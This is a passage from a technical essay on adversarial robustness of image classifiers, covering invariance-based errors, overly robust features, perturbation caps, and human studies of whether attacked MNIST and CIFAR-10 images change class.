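In the two-feature example, only x₁ mattered to people, but in an image nearly any pixel can matter, depending on what the other pixels show. The norms that attacks use depend only on the sizes of the changes, so shuffling the changes among the pixels would leave the perturbation's ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms the same. A perturbation that forms a new pen stroke therefore has the same norms as one that scatters the same changes over the picture.

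For example, suppose an image shows a 1 as a white bar 20 pixels tall and 2 wide. Moving the bar two pixels sideways turns 40 pixels black and 40 white, a distance of 80 in ℓ1 and 8.9 in ℓ2, but everyone still reads a 1. Adding a horizontal stroke at the top, 8 pixels long and 2 thick, turns the 1 into a 7. This changes only 16 pixels, a distance of 16 in ℓ1 and 4 in ℓ2. The 7 is therefore closer to the original than the shifted 1 is in ℓ1 and ℓ2, and equally close in ℓ∞.

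The same problem occurs in photographs. Jacobsen and colleagues altered an ImageNet picture labelled "tennis ball" and found that removing the ball took a smaller perturbation (ℓ2 norm 23.2) than one of their imperceptible changes (24.3). They treat the picture without the ball as a strawberry, but concede that the case is ambiguous because the original contained two objects.

In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, an ℓ2 change of 24.3 spread evenly alters each value by only about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Concentrated in one region, a change of 23.2 can alter all three values by 0.5 in about 718 pixels. Those pixels would fill a square of about 27 by 27 pixels, or 1.4% of the picture, which is large enough to contain a small object.

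In two unambiguous cases, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at 22. Random noise of the same norms was imperceptible. A classifier that labels the goldfinch correctly and keeps that label under every change of this size will mislabel the pineapple. They expect the same problem in any image dataset with small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

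A small ℓ∞ bound prevents an attacker from replacing an object, because no pixel can change by much. But a faint pattern over the whole picture can still change what the picture appears to show. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Co and colleagues, in which a perturbation of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and "shower curtain" is an ImageNet class. Random noise of the same size does not have this effect.

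A better distance would avoid some of these cases, but one that avoided all of them would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues prove this for distances aligned with people's labels, meaning that, for any image x, every image of the same class is closer to x than any image of a different class.

An aligned distance gives a perfect classifier, which stores one labelled example of each class and gives any new image the label of the nearest example. The label is always right, because the example from the image's own class is closer than the others. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images of the same class and 1 between two images of different classes.

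Alignment is a much stricter condition than a developer needs if they only want a small radius within which the true class never changes, so the theorem doesn't rule out a useful cap on perturbation size.

### One radius for two kinds of error

Tramèr and colleagues argue that if the distance is misaligned, no choice of the radius ε in adversarial training prevents both kinds of error.

The drawn 1 illustrates their argument. Its ℓ2 distance was 8.9 to the shifted 1 and 4 to the 7. A model that keeps its label for all changes up to 9 gets the shifted 1 right but also labels the 7 as a 1, which is an invariance-based error. A model that keeps its label only for changes up to 3 may get the 7 right, but it isn't guaranteed to recognise the shifted 1.

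A radius above d_t guarantees an error whenever the nearest input across the true boundary belongs to another valid class, while a radius below d_t only leaves errors possible, and the model may still avoid them for other reasons. This trade-off limits what a developer can ensure by choosing a radius, but it does not apply to every classifier, since Model Q makes neither kind of error.

The trade-off is also harder to manage across many images, because d_t varies from image to image. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others. A single ε may therefore be too large for a 1 that resembles a 7 and smaller than necessary for a round 0.

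The extreme case is a classifier that gives every input the same label. No perturbation can change its output, so d_f is infinite for every image it labels correctly. As Jacobsen and colleagues point out, it has no ordinary adversarial examples but is completely vulnerable to invariance-based ones. Its accuracy makes it easy to detect, since it labels only 10% of images correctly when there are ten equally common classes. Excessive robustness is harder to notice in a model that is accurate on the test set.

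### How a model becomes too robust

Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple model for MNIST that turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black, then passes the result to a neural network. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, so this step hardly affects ordinary accuracy and removes most ℓ∞ perturbations smaller than 0.5. But if someone added the missing strokes of a 4 to a 1 in a grey of 0.49, people would see a 4, while the network would still receive the same black-and-white image of a 1.

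The grey rectangle from the section on FAB shows no digit and is within 0.5 of every image in ℓ∞, so d_t is at most 0.5. This model's d_f can therefore be about as large as the maximum possible d_t, and d_t is probably much smaller for many digits.

Tramèr and colleagues explain such models by what they call overly robust features, which are properties of the data that predict the label well and resist large perturbations but don't determine what people see. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 predicts the class 8 fairly well in MNIST, though it is presumably a poor way to recognise an 8 in general. This number hardly changes under ℓ∞ noise of 0.4 because most pixels are far from 0.5.

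They formalise the idea with a small data model. A hidden variable z is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, is z/2, and its sign is the true class. The second, x₂, is also −1 or 1, and it equals z with probability

$$\frac{1+1/k}{2}.$$

There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k. In the wider world k is large. If k is 100, x₂ matches z only 50.5% of the time, so it is nearly useless for predicting z. But people who build datasets remove unusual inputs, which Tramèr and colleagues model by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. If α is 0.1, x₂ matches z 95.5% of the time.

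A model that predicts the sign of x₂ has an ordinary accuracy of at least 1 − α/2, ignoring the occasional labelling mistakes that Tramèr and colleagues also include. Since x₂ is always −1 or 1, no ℓ∞ perturbation below 1 can change its sign, so the model is equally accurate under an attack with a budget of 0.99. But x₁ is only 0.5 from zero, so a change slightly above 0.5 can reverse the true class. An attacker with the same budget of 0.99 can therefore always make the model disagree with the true class, by changing only x₁ if the model starts out right and changing nothing if it starts out wrong.

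Unlike R, this model is too robust for both classes at once. With α at 0.1, its average ℓ∞ distance to the decision boundary is 0.95, counting misclassified inputs as zero. The perfect model, which uses x₁, averages 0.5.

A minimal-norm attack on a classifier that outputs the sign of x₂ would return an example that keeps its true class, even though the perturbation is twice as long as d_t. This is because the shortest path to the decision boundary changes only x₂. R's example changed class because R, despite its errors, relied on the feature that people use. A large d_f therefore shows only that a class change is possible, and whether it happens depends on which features the model uses.

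Tramèr and colleagues also use the data model to explain fragile classifiers. They argue that the most accurate classifier adds up all the features and gives each weak one a weight of about 1/√d. An attacker who changes every weak feature by c/√d then moves the sum by about d × 1/√d × c/√d, or c. The change needed in each feature shrinks as d grows, and it doesn't change the sign of x₁. In their setup, however, the most accurate classifier doesn't seem to be fragile. It would use x₁ alone, because x₁ reveals z exactly and the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the other features. The argument works better in a variant they mention only in passing, where x₁ is hard for the model to learn.

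The same data model suggests that randomising x₂ and the weak features during training would force a classifier to rely on x₁. For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues rotated and shifted the digits slightly during training, which made robustness to large ℓ∞ changes harder to achieve. The resulting models agreed with people more often on class-changing inputs, though those trained for large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

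### When the smallest perturbation is the safest

Minimal-norm attacks are still suitable for fragile models. If d_f is far below d_t, the shortest successful perturbation is the least likely to change the true class. On the ordinarily trained MNIST network, Croce and Hein measured an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.066 with FAB, roughly a fifth of the 0.3 at which Tramèr and colleagues changed the class of some digits. On the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, the average was 0.326. The risk of changing the true class therefore grows as models become more robust.

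On CIFAR-10, FAB's average perturbations for the ordinary network and the ℓ∞-trained network are both below the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. A typical FAB perturbation for these networks is therefore no larger than what researchers already accept as small. Some images are much farther from the decision boundary than average, so they need larger perturbations, which are more likely to change the true class.

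A fixed-budget attack can change the true class even when a shorter perturbation would have kept it. Model P has a class-preserving error at an ℓ2 distance of 0.34, where the minimal-norm attack would have stopped. With a budget of 5, PGD would cross the decision boundary there and keep raising the loss until it reached about (−0.21, −4.75). At that point x₁ is negative, so the true class has changed and P's negative label is correct. The same applies to any budget that is large compared with d_f, since PGD usually uses all of it.

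Against the perfect model Q, both kinds of attack return examples whose true class has changed once the budget exceeds 1. With a budget of 1.2, PGD would end at (−0.2, 0.1), somewhat farther beyond the true boundary than a minimal-norm attack would.

When ε is below d_t, any perturbation within ε preserves the true class, whichever attack found it. FAB inside AutoAttack discards everything beyond ε, so the same guarantee covers its results and PGD's. The risk specific to minimal-norm attacks comes from uncapped runs, such as those used to compute average distances or the far end of a robustness curve.

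A cap on perturbation size helps only if it suits the norm. The FAB code in Torchattacks uses a default ε of 8/255 for every norm. That is a standard ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, but in ℓ2 it is about a seventh of the average distance that Croce and Hein found for an ordinarily trained network. A user who switched to ℓ2 without changing ε would discard almost every adversarial example and could mistake a fragile model for a robust one. If the user passes `None` for ε, the code instead uses 0.3 in ℓ∞, 1 in ℓ2 and 5 in ℓ1. An ℓ∞ cap of 0.3 is common for MNIST but far too large for photographs.

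### What a cap guarantees

A cap of ε guarantees class-preserving examples only if ε is below d_t for every image in the test. In the three-model example, d_t is 1. With a cap of 0.9, an attack finds an error in P and none in Q or R, which is correct for perturbations within that cap. With a cap of 1.2, it finds a supposed error in Q and still none in R. Setting the cap properly requires knowing d_t, which nobody can compute for real images.

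The distances between images in a dataset offer indirect evidence. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how close images with different labels are in ℓ∞. They compared every training image, and then every test image, with every training image that has a different label. SVHN is a dataset of digits from photographs of house numbers. The last column, half the smallest training distance, isn't from their paper.

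| Dataset | Typical ε | Closest training pair | Closest test and training pair | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

(Yang and colleagues left out a handful of images, such as duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures. In SVHN these were three of 73,257.)

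In every dataset, the closest pair of differently labelled images is more than 2ε apart, but this isn't strong evidence that a perturbation of size ε can't change the class. Suppose a 3 and an 8 are 0.737 apart. A change of 0.737 is then enough to turn this 3 into something else, but a smaller change might also do it, producing an image that isn't in the dataset. The distance to the nearest differently labelled image is therefore an upper bound on d_t, while a safe cap requires a lower bound.

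The halfway image between the 3 and the 8 gives a tighter upper bound. People can't read it as both digits, so it is outside the class of at least one of the two originals. For that original, d_t is at most 0.37. In CIFAR-10 the same argument gives a bound of 0.106, or 27/255, for at least one image of the closest pair. A proposed cap above such a bound would be unsafe for at least one image. All four typical values of ε pass this test.

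A cap that passes this check isn't necessarily safe. The budget of 0.3 that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST also passes, but within that distance, Tramèr and colleagues' automated method changed the class that people saw in 21 of 100 test digits.

For colour photographs, the known class changes are well above the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite one study that reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images with changes of 25/255, and another that blended one CIFAR-10 class into another with changes of 32/255, while the usual budget is 8/255. The cat that resembled a shower curtain needed 16/255, while a common ImageNet budget is 4/255. In ℓ2, Scionis and colleagues used a budget of 3 for ImageNet, which is enough to change all three colour channels by 0.5 in only 12 pixels. These margins make the usual caps for photographs plausible, but someone may yet find a class change within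 those caps.

Yang and colleagues used their measurements to study whether accuracy and robustness are compatible, and they proved that they are if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two possible inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier picks the class whose nearest member is closest to the input. After a change of less than r, an input is still less than r from its own class. It is more than r from every other class, because it started at least 2r away. The classifier therefore labels every input correctly after any change smaller than r.

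"Right" here means the label of the original image. A classifier of this kind built from the MNIST training set, where r is about 0.37, would keep a training image's original label after any change smaller than r, even one that turned a 3 into an 8. The gaps between classes that make the classifier possible also allow overly robust models to fit the data. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain the inputs that expose such models, because its digits are centred and straightened.

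This is not a problem for Yang and colleagues' conclusion at the small perturbation budgets they considered, such as 0.1 for MNIST. They acknowledge that they measured particular images and not everything that could occur, and warn that relying on carefully curated benchmarks may create a false sense of security.

The distance between differently labeled images limits how robust a model can be on a dataset. If two training images with different labels are closer than 2ε, the image halfway between them is within ε of both, so a perfectly robust model would have to give it both labels. In the MNIST training set, the closest two images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so no model can be perfectly robust there at ε = 0.4, where 2ε is 0.8. A perfectly robust model is possible at ε = 0.3, though it may not be desirable.

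### Perceptual distances

Another approach replaces the norm with a measure of how similar two images look. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a neural network and compares the activations of its internal layers. Swain, Kumar and colleagues write in *SPAT* that LPIPS closely models human perception. They note that ℓ2 treats pixels as independent and often fails to match human judgments of blurring and shifting.

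LPIPS, a distance based on what a network detects in an image, addresses some of the failures above. It can in principle treat a shifted digit as a small change and a missing tennis ball as a large one. An attacker who keeps LPIPS small has to avoid changes that people would notice, which a small ℓ2 norm doesn't ensure.

But how similar two images look doesn't determine whether they share a class. Swain and colleagues mention a photograph of a person whose hair changes from black to red, which is an obvious change, but the picture still shows the same person. Conversely, a short stroke can turn a 3 into an 8 while leaving most of the image unchanged. Swain and colleagues also expect the distance at which two images stop counting as similar to vary across domains and inputs, so a single LPIPS cap would have the same problem as a single ε.

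The paper's own method, SPAT, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. SPAT changes the code instead of changing the pixels directly, and the decoder turns the new code into an image for the classifier. SPAT treats the decoder and the classifier as one model, so it can use existing methods such as PGD without modification. The results tend to look like plausible members of the dataset instead of noisy photographs.

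Searching for perturbations in an autoencoder's latent codes, rather than in pixels, can make class changes more likely. A small change to the code of a 3 may produce a clean, convincing 8. Swain and colleagues call an example invalid if the classifier assigns it to a new class and people see that class too. They report that such examples are common with an ordinary autoencoder, and that three of the four earlier studies that searched latent codes didn't mention the problem. The fourth used a separate autoencoder for each class, which becomes impractical with many classes.

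SPAT uses one autoencoder whose code has as many numbers as there are classes. Training makes the encoder produce a code that predicts the label as well as reconstructs the image. This pushes the codes of different classes apart, so a small change is less likely to move an image from one class to another. Swain and colleagues claim only that this lowers the probability of an invalid example. The encoder acts partly as a classifier, so it can make mistakes about the boundary between classes. This fits the theorem about aligned distances, because a distance that always respected the true class would need to contain a perfect classifier.

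The argument about the two boundaries doesn't depend on the choice of distance either. If an attack minimises LPIPS instead of ℓ2, both d_f and d_t change, but the attack still stops only when the classifier's label changes. Against a perfect classifier, the attack's output would still lie on or beyond the true class boundary.

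## What people see in the perturbed images

Researchers have to ask people to find out which side of the true class boundary an image is on. Studies have asked whether people notice that an image has changed, whether they still give it its original label, and whether they agree with the model's new label. The answers to these questions can differ for the same image. Someone may see coloured speckles all over a cat and still call it a cat. Someone who no longer sees a cat may agree with the model that it is a dog, or may see a frog or nothing recognisable.

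### Digits altered on purpose

In 2019 Jacobsen and colleagues tried to change the true class of MNIST digits with small perturbations, without using a classifier. For each test digit, their program took training images of other digits and tried rotating, shifting, slanting and resizing them slightly, which shouldn't change what they show. It then used the version closest to the test digit as a target.

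In ℓ0, the program grouped the pixels that differed from the target by more than 0.5 into clusters and tried copying only some of the clusters from the target. In one case, a single cluster was enough to turn an 8 into a 3. A generative model scored the candidates for how convincing they looked. Leaving out the unnecessary clusters roughly halved the number of changed pixels, to an average of 26 out of 784. In ℓ∞, the program moved each pixel towards the target by up to 0.3.

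Forty people labelled 100 altered digits for each norm, mixed with unaltered ones. They all agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, so poor handwriting had little effect on the labels.

| People's answers | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 70% gave the same new label | 48 | 14 |
| At least 70% gave the original label | 34 | 74 |
| Neither | 18 | 12 |

Jacobsen and colleagues report higher success rates, 55% in ℓ0 and 21% in ℓ∞. They seem to count an image as changed if its most common label was new, even if fewer than 70% of people chose that label. Tramèr and colleagues later reported the figure of 55 as if it followed the 70% rule, but their three counts for ℓ0 then add up to 107 instead of 100, so the correct count under that rule is probably 48.

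Jacobsen and colleagues then ran six models, five robust and one undefended, on the images whose class had changed. In ℓ∞, the robust models nearly always kept the old label. Four never agreed with people, and the fifth agreed on one image (5%). But the undefended model never agreed either, so these results alone can't show that robustness caused the disagreement. In ℓ0, the undefended model agreed with people on 54% of the images, and the robust models agreed on between 27% and 58%.

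The contrast is clearer in the 2020 study by Tramèr and colleagues, which used a ResNet-18 as the undefended model. They also added a larger ℓ∞ limit and some digits that one of them had altered by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people again labelled the images.

| Altered digits | Class changed for people | Undefended model agrees with new class | Model trained in ℓ∞ at 0.3 agrees |
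|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, automated | 55% | 80% | 56% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automated | 21% | 33% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% | – | – |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automated | 37% | 51% | 16% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% | – | – |

The 33% for the undefended model is only seven of 21 images. Stronger evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with ℓ∞ budgets between 0 and 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often about the changed digits. Even those trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than the undefended one.

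At 0.4, a person altering digits by hand in an image editor changed the class more than twice as often as the automated method did, so the method missed many possible changes. The manual success rate rose from 26% at 0.3 to 88% at 0.4, which suggests that many MNIST digits are between 0.3 and 0.4 from the true class boundary, though a more patient person might have changed more digits at 0.3. FAB's average perturbation on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, 0.326, is in the same range.

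Tramèr and colleagues also tested a network that, as Zhang and colleagues (2019) had proved, keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. It gave the original label to 96% of the automated examples at 0.4, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on 12% of the hand-altered digits. The 63% and 12% equal the shares of images that hadn't changed class, as one would expect from a model that almost never changes its answer. The proof is correct, but "correct label" in it means the label of the original image.

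### AutoAttack images from CIFAR-10

The altered digits show that an image can change class within a budget, but they don't show how often an ordinary attack causes this. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using AutoAttack in ℓ∞ at 8/255. Their CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, about three points above the previous best, and misclassified the other 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under attack.

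Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images and then the originals. For each image, they had to choose one of the ten classes and mark their confidence as low or high. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked images.

On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images. Their accuracy was 25% lower than on the same images before the attack, and each person's fell by at least 21%. GPT-4 gave the original label to 44% of the attacked images.

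The paper's more prominent figure is a human accuracy of 90.46% on all 10,000 images. Nobody labelled 7,371 of those images. The paper assumes that people would label them correctly because the model did, so the estimate can't fall below the model's own accuracy of 73.71%.

Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers, counting GPT-4, gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule 1,902 images were valid and 727 invalid. The invalid ones make up 28% of the images that fooled the model and 7% of the whole test set. (The paper often speaks of roughly 10%, which is the estimated human error rate on all 10,000 images.)

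In 39% of the invalid images, most people gave the same new label as the model. These images number about 280 and make up 11% of those recorded as fooling the model. Some show a clear bird, deer or dog that was not in the original photograph. Most of the remaining invalid images seem to show no clear object.

The model's accuracy without an attack was 93.68%, so it had already misclassified 632 of these 2,629 images. AutoAttack normally skips such images, so their "attacked" versions were probably the original photographs. Including them would make the attack's average effect on people look smaller than it was. It could also inflate the number of invalid images, because a photograph that nobody could label even before the attack would count as invalid.

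Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure of 90.46% is close to a limit they had predicted for robust models. They fitted formulas to the results of many training runs, and one formula levels off at about 90% robust accuracy however large the model and dataset become. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because another of their formulas levels off at about 87% if its loss is converted to accuracy in the same way, and because the human figure depends on 7,371 images that no person labelled.

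They propose removing the invalid images from the benchmark, which raises the model's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy from 90.46% to 96.46%. But whether an attacked image is valid depends on the model attacked. The same photograph of a horse may come to look like a dog when AutoAttack targets one network and still look like a horse when it targets another, so a list of invalid images made with one model may not apply to another. RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard still ranked models by ordinary AutoAttack accuracy in February 2025.

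### Size and direction

How much a perturbation affects people depends heavily on its direction. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) reversed the ordinary attack by changing CIFAR-10 images by at least a set ℓ2 distance while keeping the model's answer correct. In a pilot study, five people labelled these images and others with random noise of the same ℓ2 length, with the option to answer "cannot tell".

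| ℓ2 distance | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People's accuracy | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 8% |
| People answering "cannot tell" | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 83% |
| People's accuracy with random noise | 85% | 81% | 50% | 44% | 5% |

Each figure for the altered images rests on only 12 to 40 judgments, so small differences could easily be due to chance. But at a distance of 2.5, people did about as well as on the originals. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. AutoAttack's perturbations were therefore shorter than Borji's at 2.5, but they greatly reduced people's accuracy. The comparison is rough because the people and images were different, but it suggests that attacks on a robust model change images in directions that also affect people's judgments.

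Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Gaziv and colleagues that supports this. Gaziv's team found that small ℓ2 perturbations of ImageNet photographs fooled people more easily if the attacked network had first been made robust. Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that examples made with ordinary networks could also fool people, but only when people saw them briefly.

### Noticing the change

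Attack papers often describe their perturbations as imperceptible, which means that people don't notice the change, not that they label the image the same way. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested whether people notice such changes, using 330 participants recruited online. They resized bird photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and attacked one of two networks in ℓ∞ at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They don't name the attack used for the survey.

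Each participant saw ten birds in five versions, the original and one for each budget, and judged whether each image had been perturbed. People nearly always missed the changes at 1/255. They spotted most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255.

These rates may be higher than in everyday viewing, because participants had seen examples of perturbed images beforehand and saw several versions of each bird. They can't have reached these rates by always answering "perturbed", which was correct for four fifths of the images, because they would then also have spotted the changes at 1/255.

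Redgrave and Czajka didn't ask participants to name the species, so their study can't show whether any bird changed class. A photograph with obvious grain at 8/255 may still show the same warbler. They conclude that small perturbations are more dangerous because a human operator is unlikely to catch them. This is a reasonable argument about security, but whether the model's new label is wrong doesn't depend on whether an operator notices the tampering.

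### When people agree with the model

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports two perturbed CIFAR-100 images for which people mostly agreed with the model's new label. The model was a self-ensemble, which combines predictions from several layers of one network and from copies of the image at several resolutions. An attack at 8/255 changed its answer from house to road on one image and from sea to mountain on the other. When Fort showed both perturbed images at a lecture in 2024 and offered a few classes to choose from, the audience mostly answered "road" and "mountain".

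Fort says that such images were not rare among the successful attacks, but the evidence is thin, because it consists of two selected images with no count of the answers. A short list of classes also makes agreement more likely. Someone who sees a grey smear may choose "road" from a list of four even if they would not have thought of it unprompted.

The rest of the note describes an error in how an attack limited the size of its perturbations. Zhang and colleagues had reported in 2024 that an attack within 8/255 reduced this defence's accuracy to almost zero. Their code ran PGD for up to 20 rounds, but it applied the budget relative to the previous round's output instead of the original image. Perturbations grew by about 8/255 per round and reached as much as 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the mistake. With the budget enforced, Fort measured a preliminary robust accuracy of more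 than 20% on a stronger version of the defence. If people had labelled the oversized examples, their confusion would have been wrongly attributed to perturbations within 8/255.

### Do robust models share people's boundaries?

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, found that robust models have not learned roughly the same class boundaries as people, even if attacks on these models sometimes change what people see. They tested four ImageNet models, all adversarially trained in ℓ∞ at 4/255, on images designed to make two of the models disagree.

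The images came from a generator trained on ImageNet, not from perturbed photographs. An evolutionary search adjusted the generator's inputs until one model assigned high confidence to one class and another model to a different class, such as lion and garbage truck. Six pairs of models, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images. Ten of the sixty participants judged each image, choosing between the two classes and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

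Each model's answers matched people's on 48.6% to 51.3% of the images designed to target it, while a person's choice matched the majority answer of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models' answers matched people's no more often when all ten people gave the same answer or when they said they were certain.

The word "chance" is a little misleading. The two targeted models disagree on every image, and people can choose only between those two answers, so each choice agrees with exactly one model. Average agreement across the four models must therefore be about 50%, however good they are. The informative result is that no model stood out. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose judgments followed one model's predictions, that model agreed with them 85.5% to 87.9% of the time, so a single model with human-like boundaries would have clearly beaten the other three.

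Models that the images did not target provide a fairer comparison. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust models from RobustBench on all 1,008 images. On average, a model agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust models among the 17 didn't agree with people more often, but all of them came from the top of the leaderboard, so their robustness varied little. The images were chosen because robust models disagree about them, so agreement would presumably be much higher on ordinary photographs.

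### How both findings can hold

Bartoldson and colleagues studied a different part of the space of possible images from Reznik and colleagues. AutoAttack stays within 8/255 of a real photograph, while the generator could produce anything that looked roughly like an ImageNet picture. Adversarial training doesn't specify where class boundaries should lie far from the training photographs, and Reznik and colleagues don't regard the disagreement as a failure of robustness in the technical sense.

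The two-feature example from the last section shows how the same boundary can produce both results. The true class is the sign of x₁, and a fairly robust model uses the score x₁ + 0.5x₂. The shortest path from the input (1, 0.1) to the model's boundary ends at (0.16, −0.32). This path changes mostly x₁, the feature that people use, and ends close to the true boundary, where a person with slightly noisy judgment might well agree with the model's new label. An unrestricted search would find inputs such as (1, −3). The model scores this input −0.5 and classifies it as negative, while people are as sure as before that it is positive.

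Human and model judgments overlap only partly, even on images close to photographs. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, people still gave the original label to most of the images that fooled the model, and agreed with the model's new label for about one in nine. That is enough to affect a benchmark, but if the model had human class boundaries, people would agree with nearly every new label.

Reznik and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues (2020) with consistent results. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 images designed to make a robust and a non-robust model disagree, people tended to agree with the robust one. When both models were robust, people often couldn't recognise anything in the images. Adversarial training seems to bring a model's boundaries closer to people's without making them the same.

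### Sources of error

CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, and people mislabel some of them even without an attack. In Borji's pilot, accuracy on unaltered images was 85%. If a study showed only attacked images, the other 15% would be wrongly attributed to the attack. Having people label the originals too solves much of this problem, but only if the analysis uses those labels. Bartoldson and colleagues compare accuracy before and after the attack, but they decide whether an image is invalid from the attacked version alone.

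The answer choices also affect the results. Someone who recognizes nothing in an image but has to choose one of ten classes will still be right about a tenth of the time, or about half the time with two classes. Bartoldson and colleagues tried to account for guessing by collecting confidence ratings and usually requiring two correct answers. Borji addressed it more directly by offering a "cannot tell" option. At an ℓ2 distance of 8, 37% of answers were right, 37% were "cannot tell", and 26% named a wrong class. In a forced-choice study, the last two groups would have looked much the same.

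Images on or near the true boundary between classes are hard to classify under any rule that counts people's labels. Suppose ten people label a digit exactly halfway between a 3 and an 8, and each is equally likely to give either answer. There is a 34% chance that at least seven of them will agree, and a 70% rule would then assign a clear class to an ambiguous digit. With three people, at least two will always agree, so a majority rule would always assign a class. This matters for minimal-norm attacks on very robust models, because the smallest successful perturbation may end near both the model's boundary and the true one.

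Saving an example as an ordinary image file can also change the model's answer. FAB's outputs lie very close to the decision boundary, and saving rounds each pixel value to the nearest of 256 levels, a change of up to 0.002. That is about a third of FAB's average ℓ∞ perturbation on an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network. If the rounding restores the original label, people will be judging an image that no longer fools the model. Researchers should therefore rerun the model on the file that people will see.

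The labellers are another source of error. Bartoldson et al. used three colleagues who knew CIFAR-10 and worked at their own pace over several days. They may have recognised more than a casual viewer would, and three people are too few to show how much viewers differ.

### What is known about FAB's own examples

None of these studies separately measured how people label images from FAB or any other minimal-norm attack on a classifier. Bartoldson and colleagues don't report which attack produced each of their 2,629 images. Some may have come from FAB, which AutoAttack runs only on images where APGD has failed.

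The study is still useful evidence about minimal-norm examples within 8/255. APGD's perturbations usually reach the 8/255 limit, so minimal-norm perturbations of the same images would usually be smaller, and fewer of them would probably have changed the image's class. This isn't certain, because the smaller perturbation may point in a different direction.

The other 7,371 images would need a separate test, because nobody labelled adversarial examples made from them. AutoAttack found no error for these images within 8/255, so unless it missed something, an uncapped minimal-norm attack would have to perturb them by more than that. The resulting examples are the most likely to change class, and they would make up almost three quarters of the attack's output on this model. The share of class changes among them could be much higher than 28%, but it could also be lower if the model resisted attack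 on these images because their objects were especially clear.

For MNIST, the altered digits show that an image can change class at the distances FAB reaches on a robust network. They can't show how often FAB's own examples change class, because FAB may perturb the image in a different direction.

A direct study would run FAB, with no cap on perturbation size, on several networks ranging from fragile to very robust. People would see each resulting image alongside the original and a copy with a random perturbation of the same length, and could answer "cannot tell" when asked for the class. Their answers would show how quickly class changes become more common as the distance grows, and how much of the effect comes from the direction of the attack.

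## How the two kinds of attack rank models

A minimal-norm evaluation and a fixed-budget evaluation can rank the same models differently, either because one attack finds errors that the other misses or because the evaluators summarise the errors differently. One evaluator may report robust accuracy at a single budget, while the other reports an average distance or the area under the robustness curve.

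These causes can be separated because either kind of attack can produce either summary. In the largest recent comparison, changing the summary shifted the models' rankings much more than changing the attack did.

### Two curves that cross

Suppose models U and V both classify five images correctly, and the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input is known for each image.

| Model | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Average |
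|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| V | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.00 |

At ε = 0.5, robust accuracy is 100% for U and 60% for V. At ε = 0.9, it falls to 0% for U and stays at 60% for V. U ranks first by robust accuracy at ε = 0.5, but V ranks first by average distance. The distances are exact, so a better attack would not remove this disagreement.

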